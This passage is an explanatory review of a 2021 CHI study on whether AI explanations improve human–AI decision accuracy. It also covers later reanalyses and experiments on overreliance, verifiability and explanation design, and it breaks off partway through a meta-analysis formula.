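# Bansal et al. (2021) on AI explanations and human–AI team performance

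## The question the study asked and how it was designed

In a 2021 experiment, people advised by an AI made more accurate decisions than either people or the AI working alone, whichever form of advice they saw. Human–AI teams that saw explanations of the advice were not significantly more accurate than teams that saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), presented at CHI, a research conference on human–computer interaction, reports an experiment on AI-assisted decision making. In this setting, a machine-learning model recommends an answer, and a person sees the recommendation and decides. Developers have built such systems to help doctors predict which patients will return to hospital and to help judges decide on bail, where law or ethics may rule out leaving the decision to a machine. Explainable AI is the branch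 of research that tries to show people why a model gave its answer. Much of its appeal here comes from the hope that people who see the reasons for a recommendation will notice when those reasons are bad and overrule it.

### The terms

Suppose an office worker uses a filter to help her check emails for scams. Out of 100 emails, she would judge 70 correctly alone, and the filter would judge 85 correctly alone. If they get 80 right together, the filter has helped her, but the office would get better results from the filter alone. If they get 90 right, they have reached complementary performance, which means the team is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone.

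Now the filter marks one email as a scam with a confidence of 80%, meaning the probability it gives to that verdict. Its confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts it gives at that level turn out right. The filter may also highlight the words "verify your account" as an explanation, which is information given with a single recommendation to show or argue why the AI made it. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, as when the worker deletes a genuine invoice because the filter called it a scam. If she opens a real scam despite a correct warning, she is rejecting right advice, which is underreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure these behaviours, adopts a definition that requires the person to tell good advice from bad and then act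 on the difference.

### What earlier studies had left out

By 2021, several user studies had found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight of them and found that in every case the AI alone would have done better than the human–AI team. They noted one possible exception outside the eight, a 2005 study of book recommendations by Bilgic and Mooney, but it had not compared explanations with a simple baseline such as a confidence score.

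Two of the eight show the pattern. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Unassisted people scored 51.1%, about chance, while the AI scored 87.0% and the team 74.6%. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people guess from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Unassisted people scored 65%, the AI 75% and the team 73%.

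Bansal and colleagues presented all eight as studies in which explanations had raised team accuracy, but neither of these two fits that description well. In the hotel study, the 74.6% came from people who saw the AI's verdict and a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate, but no explanation. People who saw the verdict with highlighted words reached 72.5%, compared with 61.9% for those who saw only the verdict, so explanations helped, but no more than the statement of accuracy did. In the income study, only nine people saw explanations, and their accuracy was, if anything, lower. The point about the AI working alone still holds.

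A large gap between human and AI accuracy makes almost any encouragement to follow the AI look useful. Let *H* be the person's accuracy and *A* the AI's, and suppose the person accepts the AI's answer on a share *s* of cases without knowing which answers are right. The team's accuracy is then *H* + *s*(*A* − *H*). With the hotel-review figures, accuracy rises steadily as *s* grows, and blindly accepting about 65% of the AI's answers is enough to reach 74.6%. Zhang and colleagues had already made this criticism, arguing that anything that advertises the AI's superiority will raise the score. Lai and Tan found that even randomly placed highlights made people follow the AI more often.

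Bansal and colleagues suggested two reasons why the earlier teams performed worse than the AI alone. The AI was much more accurate than the people, who probably got wrong most of what it got wrong, so they may have had few chances to correct it. People may also have adopted a crude rule, such as always or never trusting the AI, because of how the collaboration was designed, including the incentives, the format of the explanation and whether the AI's uncertainty was visible.

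The omission continued after the paper was published. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) observe that research showing that teams outperform unassisted people often does not compare the teams with the AI alone. They take their definition of complementary performance from the 2021 study.

### Equal partners and a harder baseline

Bansal and colleagues therefore measured people's accuracy on the tasks, then chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate. If the human is 85% accurate and the AI 84%, then by the formula above, blindly accepting the AI's answers changes the team's accuracy by no more than a point, however often the human does it. A substantial gain has to come from accepting the AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones, which explanations should help people do. The researchers granted that unequal partners can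 also complement each other if their errors are independent, but thought the effect would be harder to see. They argued that if explanations could not help partners of equal skill, they would be even less likely to help partners of very different skill.

Two partners can be equally accurate and still make the same mistakes. In the income study, the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so knowing when to doubt the AI did little to help them find a better answer. In *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, the dissertation that contains the experiment, Bansal (2021) compares the problem to tennis, where the top-ranked player is not necessarily the best doubles partner.

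The other decision was what to compare explanations against. Every team in the main experiment saw the AI's confidence, and the baseline team saw only the recommendation and the confidence. Most machine-learning models can produce a confidence score that tracks their chance of error, and earlier research had found that people decide better when they can see how uncertain a prediction is. Zhang and colleagues had found that showing the score made participants switch to the AI's answer more often when the AI was more than 80% sure, although it did not raise their final accuracy. An explanation takes longer to read than a percentage, so it should help more. Because no group saw a recommendation without a confidence score, the experiment cannot show what explanations would do for people who have no score.

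### Tasks, participants and pay

The researchers wanted tasks that online workers could do with little training, and they chose three. In the first two, workers judged whether a review was mostly positive or mostly negative, with beer reviews in one task and book reviews in the other. In the third, they answered logical reasoning questions like those in the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), each with four options and one correct answer.

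| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per participant | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| AI accuracy on those items | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Unassisted human accuracy in pilot | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Participants | 566 | 552 | 508 |
| Typical time per item | 17 seconds | 17 seconds | about a minute |

For the reviews, the researchers kept only examples with a clear right answer and chose 50 so that the AI got 42 right. The AI was RoBERTa, a language model that they trained further for each type of task. Its answers on the reviews were accurate, but its confidence was poorly calibrated. They corrected the confidence scores with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases from the model's raw scores to how often it was right.

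The 1,626 participants were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with good records on earlier tasks. Each passed a short screening test and then worked in a single condition. There were seventeen groups, six for each set of reviews and five for the LSAT, and Bansal and colleagues report about 100 people in each. They describe the 1,626 as recruits, of whom 84% passed screening and filtering on the reviews and 35% on the LSAT. However, their figures are consistent only if 1,626 is the number of people who remained.

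After each item, participants learned whether their answer was correct, so they could work out over the session how much to trust the AI. Few people who use AI advice at work get feedback this quickly.

On the reviews, each correct answer earned 5 cents, with an extra 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%. A participant who always copied the AI would score 84% and miss both bonuses. To pass 90%, a participant who started from the AI's answers had to correct at least four of its eight mistakes and add none. The LSAT incentives did less to discourage copying. Each correct answer paid 30 cents, and the bonuses began at 30%, 50% and 85% accuracy, so always copying the AI, which was right 65% of the time, would clear the two lower thresholds.

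### What participants saw

People in the human-alone condition saw the review on the left of the screen and two buttons, positive and negative, on the right. In the confidence-only condition, an AI called Marvin recommended an answer by hovering over one of the buttons, with its confidence printed underneath. Participants saw this recommendation from the start, before they had formed their own view.

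Explain-Top-1 added highlights to the words in the review that had pushed the model most strongly towards its answer, using the colour of the button it recommended. Explain-Top-2 also highlighted the words that pointed to the opposite answer, in the other button's colour, so that the participant saw the evidence for both answers.

The researchers based the Adaptive condition on a pilot with 50 beer reviews and a simpler model. In the pilot, Explain-Top-1 slightly improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, and Explain-Top-2 softened both effects. To try to combine the benefits of the two, Adaptive explained only the recommended answer when the AI was confident and explained both answers when it was not. In one example, Marvin wrongly called a book review positive at 62.7% confidence, and the screen highlighted both the most positive and the most negative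 sentence. The threshold was the AI's median confidence, 89.2% for beer and 88.9% for books, which put 25 reviews on each side. The AI was wrong on seven of the 25 reviews below the threshold and one of the 25 above it, so low confidence alone already signaled most of its mistakes.

Pilot participants had also complained that some highlights made no sense, so for the reviews the researchers ran a second version of Adaptive, in which one of them hand-picked a short, convincing passage for each side.

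The automatic highlights came from LIME, a method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). Ribeiro also co-wrote the 2021 study. LIME treats the model as a black box. It makes many copies of a review with words deleted at random and records the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a linear model *g*, which gives each word a weight, to imitate the real model *f* on those copies. The fit minimises the sum of π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over all copies *z*, where π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original. Only a small fixed number of words may have a nonzero weight, and those words become the explanation.

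LIME shows which words influenced a model's prediction, but it doesn't directly show whether the prediction is right. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to examine a classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones. The classifier was 94% accurate on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. A reader who sees that knows to distrust the classifier. A misjudged beer review is harder to spot, because the highlighted words may be sensible signs of praise in a review that ends negatively.

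Highlighting did not work for the LSAT, where an answer may depend on a contradiction between two statements rather than on any single word. The researchers found no automated method that wrote reasonable explanations, so people wrote them. One author condensed a test-preparation book's explanations of the correct answers to at most two sentences each. The book did not explain the wrong options, so the researchers wrote supporting arguments for those in the same tone and at the same length. Participants saw the argument for Marvin's choice, or for its top two choices, in a separate panel on the right that was meant to discourage blind agreement. The researchers rescaled the confidence figures for the top two choices to add up to 100%. The explanations did not describe the model's reasoning, and when Marvin chose a wrong answer, participants read a competent argument for it.

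### The four hypotheses

H1 was that explaining only the recommended answer would lead to better team performance than explaining both answers. H2 was that Explain-Top-1, the better of the two existing strategies in the pilot, would do no better than showing the AI's confidence. H3 was that Adaptive explanations would improve performance. H4 was that higher-quality explanations would increase that improvement, and the study used the hand-picked passages to test this. H4 did not apply to the LSAT because people had written all the explanations for it.

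Unlike the other hypotheses, H2 predicts no difference, and failing to find a difference cannot prove that there is none. Individual scores on the beer reviews varied by five or six percentage points around the group average. With roughly 95 people per group, a standard power calculation suggests that the experiment would usually have detected a gap of two or three points between teams but could easily have missed a smaller one.

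## What the experiment found and what reanalyses of its data add

### Accuracy on the three tasks

On all three tasks, every group that had Marvin's advice was more accurate on average than Marvin alone and than people working alone. On the beer reviews, Marvin scored 84% and unassisted people averaged 82%, five points below the pilot group. People who saw only Marvin's answer and confidence averaged 89%, about two and a half more correct reviews out of 50 than Marvin. If they had accepted Marvin's answers at random and used their own judgment for the rest, they would have averaged between 82% and 84%, so they must have had some skill in choosing which answers to accept.

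The confidence-only group got 2.2% more right than unassisted people on the book reviews, about 8.5% more on the beer reviews and 20.1% more on the LSAT. Bansal and colleagues attribute these differences to how much people's mistakes overlapped with Marvin's. People did worse on the beer reviews Marvin got right than on the ones it got wrong, so each could make up for the other's weaknesses. With books, people and Marvin tended to make mistakes on the same reviews. The LSAT followed the beer pattern, and its questions were hard enough to leave plenty of room for improvement.

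Explanations did not raise accuracy any further. On beer, people who saw Explain-Top-1 averaged 88%, against 89% for confidence only. The p-value was .24, which means that a gap at least this large would appear about 24% of the time if the highlights made no difference. The other comparisons gave similar results:

| Comparison (p-values) | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain-Top-1 and confidence only | .24 | .22 | .64 |
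| Explain-Top-1 and Explain-Top-2 | .40 | .42 | .68 |
| Adaptive and confidence only | .31 | .28 | .87 |
| Adaptive with hand-picked passages and with automatic highlights | .19 | .43 | – |

None of these is close to the usual .05 threshold. The results were consistent with H2, which predicted that Explain-Top-1 would do no better than confidence, but did not support the other three hypotheses. Explaining one answer was not significantly better than explaining two, and the Adaptive method did not raise accuracy, even when a person had picked the passages.

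Participants nevertheless liked the explanations that people had prepared. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked passages said Marvin's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for the LSAT. A developer who relied on a user survey would have concluded that these explanations worked.

The researchers also coded 409 participants' descriptions of how they had used Marvin. About 47% took its answer as a starting point, 25% checked it after making up their own minds, 22% mostly ignored it and 6% mostly followed it. Ninety people mentioned the confidence score, and about a quarter of them had a cutoff below which they distrusted Marvin, usually between 80% and 100%. People mentioned confidence equally often whether or not they had seen explanations, so Bansal and colleagues concluded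 that the score was the main information people used. People's accounts of their own decisions are weak evidence for this conclusion, but if it is right, it would help explain why the explanations added so little.

### When Marvin was right and when it was wrong

The average differences are small because larger effects in opposite directions partly cancel. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, Explain-Top-1 made people more accurate when Marvin was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A beer review has only two possible answers, so lower accuracy on Marvin's mistakes means that the highlights increased overreliance by leading people to accept more wrong advice.

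The two effects can cancel out even when they differ greatly in size, because Marvin was right much more often than it was wrong. If explanations raised accuracy by one point on the 84% of reviews that Marvin got right, overall accuracy would rise by 0.84 points. A loss of 5.25 points on the other 16% would cancel that gain. On the LSAT, where Marvin was right 65% of the time, a loss of about 1.9 points on the questions it got wrong would cancel a one-point gain on the rest.

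Bansal and colleagues had expected the automatic highlights to look odd when Marvin was wrong, but an informal check showed that the highlights usually marked plausible evidence for its mistakes. Psychologists had already found that people are more likely to agree with someone who gives an explanation, even when the explanation is wrong.

For book reviews, however, Explain-Top-1 improved accuracy on the reviews Marvin got wrong by about 5% over showing confidence alone. The abstract's claim that explanations make people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it is correct, therefore fits only two of the three tasks.

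The researchers suggest that most people could see Marvin's mistakes on the book reviews and learned to rely on it less. One participant stopped following Marvin's advice after it led to two wrong answers. Among participants whose descriptions the researchers coded, about 30% on the book task said they mostly ignored Marvin, compared with 23% on beer and 11% on the LSAT. But many of Marvin's mistakes on beer were also easy to spot, and the highlights made matters worse there. A clearer difference is that the book task had few reviews that Marvin got right and people found hard, so participants had less reason to trust it. The experiment did not test either explanation.

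The Adaptive method changed people's behaviour in the intended direction. When Marvin's confidence was low and the screen showed evidence for both answers, people agreed with it less often than they did under Explain-Top-1. This did not significantly improve accuracy, partly because Marvin was wrong on only seven of the 25 low-confidence reviews. Someone who became more sceptical of all 25 would spoil about 18 correct answers for every seven mistakes they fixed. To improve their accuracy, people had to become more sceptical of the seven wrong answers in particular. On the LSAT, they also had to find the correct answer among the three remaining options.

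### Limits of the evidence

Splitting the results by whether Marvin was right leaves only eight wrong answers in each set of reviews and seven on the LSAT, and neither the paper nor its appendix reports a significance test for the split. Nearly a hundred people in each group judged each item, which makes the averages for those items fairly precise but doesn't show that other reviews would give the same result. If the highlights on one of the eight misjudged book reviews had led an extra 40% of people to the right answer, that review alone would have raised average accuracy on the eight by five points.

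The evidence on overall accuracy is stronger. In the beer review task, the reported averages and the spread of scores suggest that the true effect of Explain-Top-1 was between a loss of about two and a half points and a gain of about half a point. Explain-Top-1 may therefore have modestly reduced accuracy, but it is unlikely to have improved it much.

The choice of reviews may have favoured the confidence score. Even after the researchers recalibrated Marvin, its confidence exceeded 99% on many of the available reviews. People learn little from a score that is nearly always 99%, so the researchers used only reviews with confidence below 99% and spread them across that range. Explanations might compare better with confidence scores in a system whose scores rarely vary.

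Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to experts making high-stakes decisions. They tested only highlighted words and short written arguments, and measured only their effect on accuracy. Among participants who mentioned the explanations, 27% in the beer-review task and 32% in the book-review task said that the highlights helped them read faster, a benefit the study did not set out to measure. Seeing the AI's answer first may also have anchored participants' judgment, so explanations might work differently if people answered first.

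### Accepting advice on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the LSAT data and found that making people warier of the AI, an obvious remedy for trusting it too much, would have helped very little. They separated the accuracy people lose by accepting advice too often or too rarely from the accuracy they lose by accepting it on the wrong cases.

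Suppose an office worker and a scam filter each judge the same ten emails. They agree on two and are both right. They disagree on the other eight, and each is right on four of those, so each would score six out of ten alone. The rational baseline is the better of the two solo scores, which here is six. The rational benchmark is the expected score of an ideal chooser who sees each email and both verdicts and always picks the verdict more likely to be right. If the emails contain enough clues to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is ten, so combining the worker and the filter can add at most four points.

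In practice, the worker accepts five of the filter's verdicts on the eight disagreements, three of them right and two wrong. She rejects the other three, two of which are wrong, and ends up with seven correct answers. To see how much she loses by accepting too often, Guo and colleagues would have the ideal chooser accept five verdicts too. The chooser accepts the four right ones and one wrong one, and gets nine answers correct.

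| | Correct out of ten |
|---|---|
| Worker alone or filter alone (rational baseline) | 6 |
| Worker with the filter's advice | 7 |
| Ideal chooser who must accept five of the filter's verdicts | 9 |
| Ideal chooser with no restriction (rational benchmark) | 10 |

The drop from ten to nine is the reliance loss, and the drop from nine to seven is the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues divide each by the distance between the baseline and the benchmark. If *R*₀ is the baseline, *R* the benchmark, *R*ₘ the restricted chooser's score and *B* the person's actual score, then:

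- reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀), here 1/4 or 25%
- discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀), here 2/4 or 50%

The remaining 25% is the worker's improvement over the baseline. If she had accepted two right verdicts and two wrong ones, and rejected two other right ones, her reliance loss would still have been zero, because four is the ideal number to accept.

On the LSAT, participants in every condition, including those who saw no explanations, accepted Marvin's answer more often than an ideal chooser would have. But the reliance loss was small, and most of the shortfall was discrimination loss. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. Guo and colleagues confirmed that every group beat both the human alone and the AI alone, but the groups covered only a small part of the distance from the baseline to the benchmark. Guo and colleagues' introduction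 nevertheless cites the 2021 paper among studies in which teams did worse than the AI, perhaps because of that paper's review of earlier work.

These results suggest that general warnings about Marvin's fallibility would have achieved little, because participants needed to know which of its answers to doubt. Guo and colleagues propose explanations that describe when an AI tends to be right, whereas LIME describes only how it reached an answer. They add that people can accept advice on the wrong cases because they misjudge either the AI's chance of being right or their own, and their method does not separate the two causes.

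The size of the discrimination loss depends on how good the ideal chooser is. In the main analysis, Guo and colleagues trained and scored the chooser on the same data, so it could exploit patterns that no real person could know. This sets the benchmark too high and so overstates the loss. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which understates the loss, and discrimination loss was still the larger of the two losses.

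Another difficulty is that the method requires each person's own answer from before they saw the advice. The 2021 participants never gave one, so the reanalysis has to estimate what they would have answered alone. Guo and colleagues also left out the reviews, saying that the conclusions were the same for both kinds of task. But explanations worked so differently on the book reviews that the finding about discrimination loss is secure only for the LSAT.

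### What an explanation can add

To make better decisions, people need information they don't have or aren't using. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) set out to measure how much of this information an explanation can provide. They first proved that many explanations give an ideal reasoner no such information.

Let *x* be the review, *ŷ* the AI's prediction and *s* the correct answer. The explanation *z* is computed from the review and the prediction, so *z* = *E*(*x*, *ŷ*) for some fixed procedure *E*. Anyone who knows *x* and *ŷ* and can carry out the procedure already knows what *z* will be. Seeing it cannot change the probability they give to any answer:

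P(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = P(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*)

The best decision and its expected accuracy stay the same because the probabilities do. If the reasoner has all of the model's inputs, the model's prediction is also redundant, for the same reason.

The proof assumes the person sees all of the model's input. A doctor who hasn't seen a blood test that the model used could learn something from an explanation that mentions it. The proof also assumes the explanation comes from the input and prediction alone. The LSAT explanations do not meet this condition, and some of them drew on a book's correct answers. However, an ideal reasoner could solve an LSAT question without help. Most importantly, the proof assumes the reasoner has unlimited ability to calculate and complete knowledge of how reviews relate to their correct labels.

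Real people have neither, so explanations can still help them. Someone who skims a long review may miss a decisive sentence that a highlight would point out. Someone who understands the review but often chooses carelessly might use the highlights to judge whether the prediction is likely to be right. But someone who knows nothing about how the text, the predictions and the correct answers are related gains nothing unless the explanation directly conveys something about the answer, such as the probability that the AI is right.

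Guo and colleagues then reanalysed the review data. They estimated how much each type of explanation changed people's accuracy compared with confidence alone, with a 95% interval for each estimate:

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Beer reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Explain-Top-1 | −1 (−2 to 0) | +1 (0 to 2) |
| Explain-Top-2 | −2 (−3 to −1) | 0 (−1 to 1.4) |
| Adaptive, automatic highlights | −1 (−2 to 0) | +1 (0 to 2) |
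| Hand-picked passages | 0 (−1 to 1) | 0 (−1 to 1) |

The clearest effect was harmful, as highlighting the evidence for both answers made people about two points less accurate on beer reviews. The 2021 paper gives no p-value for this comparison. With eight estimates and no stated correction for multiple comparisons, one such result could be due to chance. The estimates rule out large benefits on these reviews more firmly than the original tests did.

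They also estimated how much useful information the explanations contained. On the book reviews, an ideal reasoner who saw only the Explain-Top-1 highlights could improve on guessing by about half as much as one who saw the full review. But people had also read the reviews, and once the reasoner knew what they had decided without explanations, adding the highlights barely improved its accuracy, except for Explain-Top-1 on books, the same combination that helped people with Marvin's mistakes. A five-point gain on 16% of the reviews would raise overall accuracy by 0.8 points, close to the one-point gain in the table.

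Guo and colleagues also applied the method to Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where people had much more to gain. They estimated a benefit of 10 points from highlighted words and 7 from random highlights, which suggests that most of the benefit came from people following a more accurate AI rather than from the information in the highlights.

Guo and colleagues argue that a pilot without explanations could have predicted the disappointing results on the beer and book reviews. This is plausible, but they made the argument after seeing the results, and their estimates are based on only 50 reviews per task. They also had to group similar reviews to keep the ideal reasoner from memorising the answers. They warn in their appendix that the reasoner's score is a reliable upper bound only if participants see the material in the same grouped form, but the 2021 participants read the full reviews. If the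 estimates are about right, more polished highlights of the same passages would have made little difference. Explanations would have to point out what people miss, which ILIV-SHAP is designed to do. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced this method in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*.

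## Later experiments and meta-analyses on when explanations help

No one appears to have published an exact replication of the 2021 experiment, in which new participants judge the same reviews and LSAT questions with the same interface. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the original participants' answers, so their work cannot show whether other people would respond the same way. The independent evidence comes from experiments on similar questions that used other tasks and kinds of explanation.

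### Explanations from language models

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these explanations affect readers. They gave 308 participants eight two-choice factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. They prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and registered their analysis plan in advance. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. Some answers came alone, others with a paragraph of supporting detail, links to sources, or both. Participants never learned which answers were right.

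| What Theta showed | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of two accuracies: people's accuracy on the questions Theta got right and their accuracy on the ones it got wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, as they had on the beer reviews and the LSAT. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot could answer, which is probably why participants found so many of the wrong answers convincing.

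When sources were available, participants opened one only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source got 37.0% right, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the gap could overstate the value of reading the sources. The links were also genuine and mostly accurate, which is not true of every chatbot's citations.

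The best display depends on how often the assistant is right. If people behaved the same way with a better assistant than Theta, showing explanations alone would lead to higher accuracy than showing sources alone once the assistant was right about 75% of the time.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by chance in the chatbot's text, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way.

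Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in an AI's step-by-step reasoning. They showed each of 800 people the AI's moral judgment about a picture and a short text, together with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People reported an error in 69.0% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66.3% where it included invented details, but only 39.4% where it skipped an important step. They reported an error in 15.5% of cases where there was none. Confident wording made people less likely to notice errors, though it hardly changed how much they agreed with the judgment.

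Participants in Park and colleagues' study all saw an explanation and rated the AI's judgment without making a decision of their own, so their answers can't show whether explanations improve decisions. The answers do suggest that people struggle to notice what an explanation leaves out.

### Mazes, factory inspection and X-rays

Explanations can also reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people in total for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants saw a maze with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested which one could be reached from the start. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. The AI was right 80% of the time. Whenever it was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced the route carefully would catch the mistake.

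The drawn route made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, which take much longer to solve, it reduced overreliance. The other experiments changed how much effort checking took and how much it paid:

- Written directions such as "left, up, right" led to more overreliance than a drawn route, and to about as much as no explanation.
- When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.
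- People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.
- People were willing to give up more pay for a drawn route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for a drawn route than for written directions.

The drawn route also raised accuracy in the hardest mazes, though Vasconcelos and colleagues had not planned that analysis. Complementary performance is plausible here, but the experiments do not establish it. They did not test whether these teams beat the AI's 80%, and the 83.5% figure for unaided people combines mazes of all three sizes, so it doesn't show how well people do alone on the hardest ones.

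Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested explanations on experts doing realistic work. Factory workers at Siemens looked for defects in 200 pictures of electronic products, and 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. In both experiments, one group saw only a score from 0 to 100 that showed how sure the AI was that the product or lung was sound. The other group also saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the score, so the design partly resembles the 2021 comparison. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on the faulty or diseased cases with accuracy on the sound ones.

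| | Factory workers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, AI alone | 95.6% | 82.2% |
| Balanced accuracy, people with score | 88.6% | 79.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, people with score and heatmap | 96.3% | 83.8% |
| Right advice accepted, without and with heatmap | 93.5%, 98.6% | 72.4%, 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled, without and with heatmap | 86.4%, 96.9% | 57.7%, 50.8% |

Heatmaps significantly improved accuracy over the score alone in both experiments. With them, the average worker and the average radiologist were also more accurate than the AI, but only by 0.7 and 1.6 points. Senoner and colleagues designed their tests to compare the two groups of people with each other. No group worked without AI, so the experiments cannot show complementary performance.

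The factory workers became better at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The radiologists accepted more right advice but overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes, which is closer to what happened on the beer reviews. They found 90.4% of the diseased X-rays with or without heatmaps, so all their improvement came from raising fewer false alarms. The balanced accuracy implies that the share of healthy X-rays they correctly cleared rose from about 68% to 77%. The AI alone found only 71.4% of the diseased X-rays but cleared about 93% of the healthy ones. Radiologists who had been too cautious could therefore improve by following its advice more often, even without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

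### Two accounts of when explanations help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a team to the extent that it lets a person check the answer. Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the 2021 study, call this property verifiability and illustrate it with a maze. Finding a way out may mean trying many routes, but checking a proposed route means following it once. If the route crosses a wall, the person knows to reject it, but they must still solve the maze themselves because another way out may exist.

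Suppose a person can always tell whether the AI is right, accepts its answer when it is, and otherwise works alone. If *A* is the AI's accuracy and *H* the person's, and the person does as well on the AI's mistakes as on other cases, then the team's accuracy is:

*A* + (1 − *A*) × *H*

In one of Fok and Weld's examples, the AI sorts images into a thousand categories and is right only 10% of the time, while the person is right 80% of the time. The team would score 82%, so even a poor AI can raise a good person's accuracy if its answers are easy enough to check.

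Highlights in a review do not allow this kind of check. They show that the review contains some praise, but the reader still has to weigh that praise against everything else, which is the original task. Highlights can work well for other questions. For example, a highlighted sentence from a reliable encyclopedia settles where Einstein was born.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people check the AI's answer. In 21 cases they did not, and the teams failed to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In five cases they did, and the teams outperformed both. In the remaining three, two of which came from the 2021 study, the teams outperformed both without checkable explanations, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

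The table fits the theory perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld made the classifications themselves after the results were known. One of their five successes is also the maze study, which did not compare the teams' performance with the AI's. Fok and Weld also offer a testable prediction. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, showing the route to the recommended exit should not help much, but showing the shortest route to each exit should.

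The drawn routes didn't help in small mazes, even though they were just as easy to check as in large ones, so verifiability alone doesn't explain the results. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people choose whether to rely on the AI by weighing the effort of checking its answer or solving the problem themselves against the ease of accepting the answer and the risk that it is wrong. A drawn route saves little work in a small maze, which is easy anyway, but a lot in a large one, so more people check the AI's answer there. The same reasoning predicts less overreliance when mistakes are costly, as happened with the 50-cent payments.

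They suggest that in the 2021 study, the reviews were too easy for explanations to save much effort and the LSAT arguments were too hard to follow. That could explain why explanations failed to reduce overreliance, but not why they increased it in the beer review and LSAT tasks, or why Theta's explanations did too. If an explanation saves no effort, people should behave about as they would without it. To explain the increase, the account needs another assumption, such as that a fluent argument persuades people even when they don't check it.

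Researchers also risk deciding that a task was too easy only after explanations have failed to help. Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues started two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped them early because explanations did not seem to have a large effect, and later suggested that even the longer passages had been easy to skim. Participants' comments support this, but it would be a fairer test to measure how long people take to check an answer with and without an explanation before running the main experiment.

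Another way to discourage blind acceptance is to slow people down. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways to make people think before relying on an AI's advice about the nutritional content of food, including a delay before the explanation appeared. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these measures made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept right advice, and people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The cost-benefit account predicts the fall in overreliance, since accepting the AI's answer saves less time when there is a delay. But a delay gives people no new way to tell good advice from bad, and participants in the LSAT task had lost most of their accuracy by failing to do this.

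### What the meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis combines results from many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All of them had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*:

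*g* = *J* × (team average − baseline average) / *S*

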